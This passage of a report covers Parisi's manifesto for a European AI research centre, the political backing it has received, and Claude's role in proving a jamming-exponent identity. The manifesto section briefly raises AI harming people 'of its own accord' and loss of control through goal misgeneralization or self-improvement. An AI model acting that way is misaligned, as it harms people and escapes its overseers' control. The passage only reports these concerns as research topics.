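Parisi has mostly raised other concerns, about who owns AI and which countries depend on it. To address them, he proposes a public research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run jointly near Geneva. He and the Bologna mathematical physicist Pierluigi Contucci launched *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) at a meeting in that city in October 2025. They want the centre to have a small permanent staff, visiting researchers, growing computing power, and independence from companies and governments. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, scientists had called for a "CERN for AI" before, but none of the earlier attempts gained CERN's political weight.

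The manifesto's authors and first signatories include nine of the 19 leading members of the groups in Lausanne, Paris, Milan, Rome and Trieste: Parisi, Mézard, Riccardo Zecchina, Giulio Biroli, Bruno Loureiro, Matthieu Wyart, Elena Agliari, Sebastian Goldt and Jean Barbier. Hinton also signed, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent in the debate about AI risk. Zdeborová, Krzakala and Francesco Zamponi are not on that list, but this does not mean that they disagree, because the petition stayed open to new signatures.

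The English text is more specific about safety than anything in the groups' grant summaries. It calls for research into AI's risks and how to reduce them, and for common standards for evaluating them. It also proposes studying how to design AI that will not harm people, either because a user tells it to or "of its own accord". The first case is misuse, while the second includes loss of control, which goal misgeneralization could cause.

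The Italian text, published in Unibo Magazine's *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, contains none of these passages. It calls for research on AI's mechanisms, limits and potential, and supports open-source development without the English version's condition that this must not endanger the public. Both versions call for the research to include ethics and social impact from the start. Perhaps the Italian text is an earlier draft and the organisers added the safety passages later, possibly at the request of signatories such as Russell, but neither version gives its history. Either way, safety was not central enough to the proposal to appear in every version.

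The English manifesto also lists "systems that reason or self-improve" among the new kinds of AI that the centre could explore. Many people who fear loss of control consider self-improvement one of the most dangerous abilities an AI could have. So the centre, which would study how to prevent harm, might also build systems that make harm more likely.

### Concentration of power and dependence on American firms

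In February 2026 Parisi, Mézard and Contucci discussed the plan for a European AI centre at a meeting in Rome, which the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences, announced in *Un centro europeo per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). According to the academy, Parisi said that AI research had moved dramatically from public institutions to companies since the first experiments in 2015, and that democratic oversight of information and data had declined as a result. The academy's president and vice-president wanted a centre with open data and code because they did not think companies alone could guarantee transparency. Anna Maria Bernini, the Italian minister for universities and research, fully supported the proposal.

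Parisi made the same case to the opposition in June, when he spoke with Elly Schlein, the leader of the Democratic Party, at the party's headquarters in Rome. The headline of La Repubblica's *Il Nobel Parisi dialoga con Schlein* called a European centre a "democratic necessity", and the newspaper's *Parisi - Schlein, dialogo sull'IA* described the aim as a public alternative. According to the headline of Il Messaggero's *Schlein e il Nobel Parisi*, Europe needed its own AI to contain the big technology companies. In September Parisi again called public research more necessary than ever, according to ANSA's *Parisi, sull'IA più che mai necessaria una ricerca pubblica*.

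By November Parisi was also talking about what governments should do. In an interview excerpted in Zazoom's *Il Nobel Parisi* (2026), Corriere della Sera asked him about a Microsoft email outage that had affected him. He suspected a fault in the program that distributes work among servers, but said it was hard to know without a detailed report, which Microsoft might not want to publish. He said that an independent European system for bank payments would take years to build, and that Europe could not rely on American goodwill for ever. He also called for a European group of scientists and said that states must manage AI.

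A public centre would directly address dependence and secrecy if it had enough money and computing power to compete. It would do less about the concentration of power, since companies would keep their own models and data. Whether it reduced the risk of losing control would depend on what its researchers chose to study. Many who signed the proposal also stand to benefit from it, because the centre would employ and fund researchers like them. Their concerns may still be sincere, but one would expect academics to call for more public research whatever they thought about the dangers of AI.

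### How Claude proved a relation in the theory of jamming

In a lecture in Siena in December 2025, Parisi praised recent AI models for performing "extraordinary and extremely valuable tasks" but said they lacked a complete model of the world and were limited to language, according to 9colonne's *Giorgio Parisi calls for a European AI research center*. Six months later, he and Zamponi published a proof found mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model.

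The proof concerns jamming, the transition at which a disordered packing of grains becomes rigid, as sand does when compressed in a jar. In 2014 Parisi, Zamponi and three colleagues used Parisi's full scheme of replica symmetry breaking to solve a model of jammed spheres in infinitely many dimensions. In their solution, the density of neighbours at a small gap h from a sphere grows as h^(−0.41269) as h shrinks, and the probability that a contact carries a small force F falls as F^0.42311 as F shrinks.

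Wyart and collaborators had connected these two exponents by a separate argument, which assumes that a jammed packing is only just mechanically stable. The first exponent, without its minus sign, should equal 1/(2 + the second), and 1/2.42311 is 0.41269, as predicted. But in the replica solution, the relation holds exactly only if two other exponents, a and b, add up to 1. Their computed values are 0.29213 and 0.70787. The sum was 1 to any precision a computer could reach, but nobody had been able to prove that it was exactly 1.

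Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, start from two functions in the 2014 solution: f(t), which goes from 1 to 0 as t increases, and p(t), which is positive because it comes from a probability. Define three integrals over all t,

K = ∫ p f(1 − f) dt, N = ∫ p f²(1 − f) dt, D = ∫ p (f′)² dt,

where f′ is the slope of f. The crucial idea is to multiply the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrate. After two cancellations, the result is

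c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

where c is a third exponent. The 2014 work had already shown that D = 2N, a consequence of the fact that the solution is only just stable. The left-hand side is therefore zero, so either K = 0 or a + b = 1.

The last step is to rule out K = 0. This is easy if f always lies between 0 and 1, because then nothing in the integral is negative. Computer solutions had this property, but it still needed a proof. The proof derives f from a type of equation that biologists use to model how a gene spreads through a population. A solution of this equation that starts between 0 and 1 always stays in that range.

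The conversation with Claude took 40 prompts. Parisi and Zamponi first had the model study the equations numerically and write a program to test the relation with high precision, and asked for a proof only at the end. They write that one version, Opus 4.7, "essentially derived the proof by itself". They found inconsistencies in an early draft, which the model corrected, and used another version, Sonnet 4.6, to refine minor steps. The model wrote the first write-up of the proof. They checked and edited it, removed some obscure passages that the proof did not need, and published the whole conversation.

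Parisi later said that the AI had the idea but he had steered it, according to the headline of Zazoom's *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The paper describes the supervision as minimal, which gives Claude somewhat more credit. But the physicists had supplied the model of jamming, its equations, the conjecture and the stability condition, all from 2014. The new parts were the identity and the argument that K is positive. The proof also assumes that the 2014 solution exists and is unique, which mathematicians have not proved for spheres.

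Bucci (2026), in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*, explains why a language model can succeed at such work. Mathematics is a language in which one can check each statement, so a model can propose many plausible steps, such as a function to multiply by, without measuring anything in the outside world. This fits Parisi's remarks in Siena, because a system limited to language can still be very good at algebra. It also suggests that the proof is limited evidence of how far to trust AI where checking is difficult. Parisi and Zamponi still had to send back an early version, although they knew the equations as well as anyone and had strong numerical evidence that the answer was right.

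*Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* (Skuse, 2026) quotes in its headline the reaction that the work "significantly shifted my perspective on what these models can achieve in theoretical physics".

### Public concerns and the groups' own models

Searches found no statement by any of these physicists connecting a worry about AI to the solvable models that the groups study. Mézard's article about the 2024 prize does not discuss risk. At the Lincei meeting, Parisi named the study of the human brain as a scientific challenge, but its purpose was to make AI models more advanced.

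The manifesto comes closest, because it presents fundamental research as a way to explain AI's mechanisms as well as its risks. It compares such research to thermodynamics and AI to the steam engine, as Simon and colleagues do. But it does not mention teacher-student models or any other specific theory, and its signatories did not commit to changing their research topics.

Most of Parisi's public concerns, such as who owns the data centres, could not have led to a solvable model because they are not about how a network learns. But harm that an AI does of its own accord can depend on what the network has learned. The nearest existing model is the RL perceptron, which Goldt, one of the signatories, and his co-authors designed to study how rewards affect the speed and accuracy of learning.
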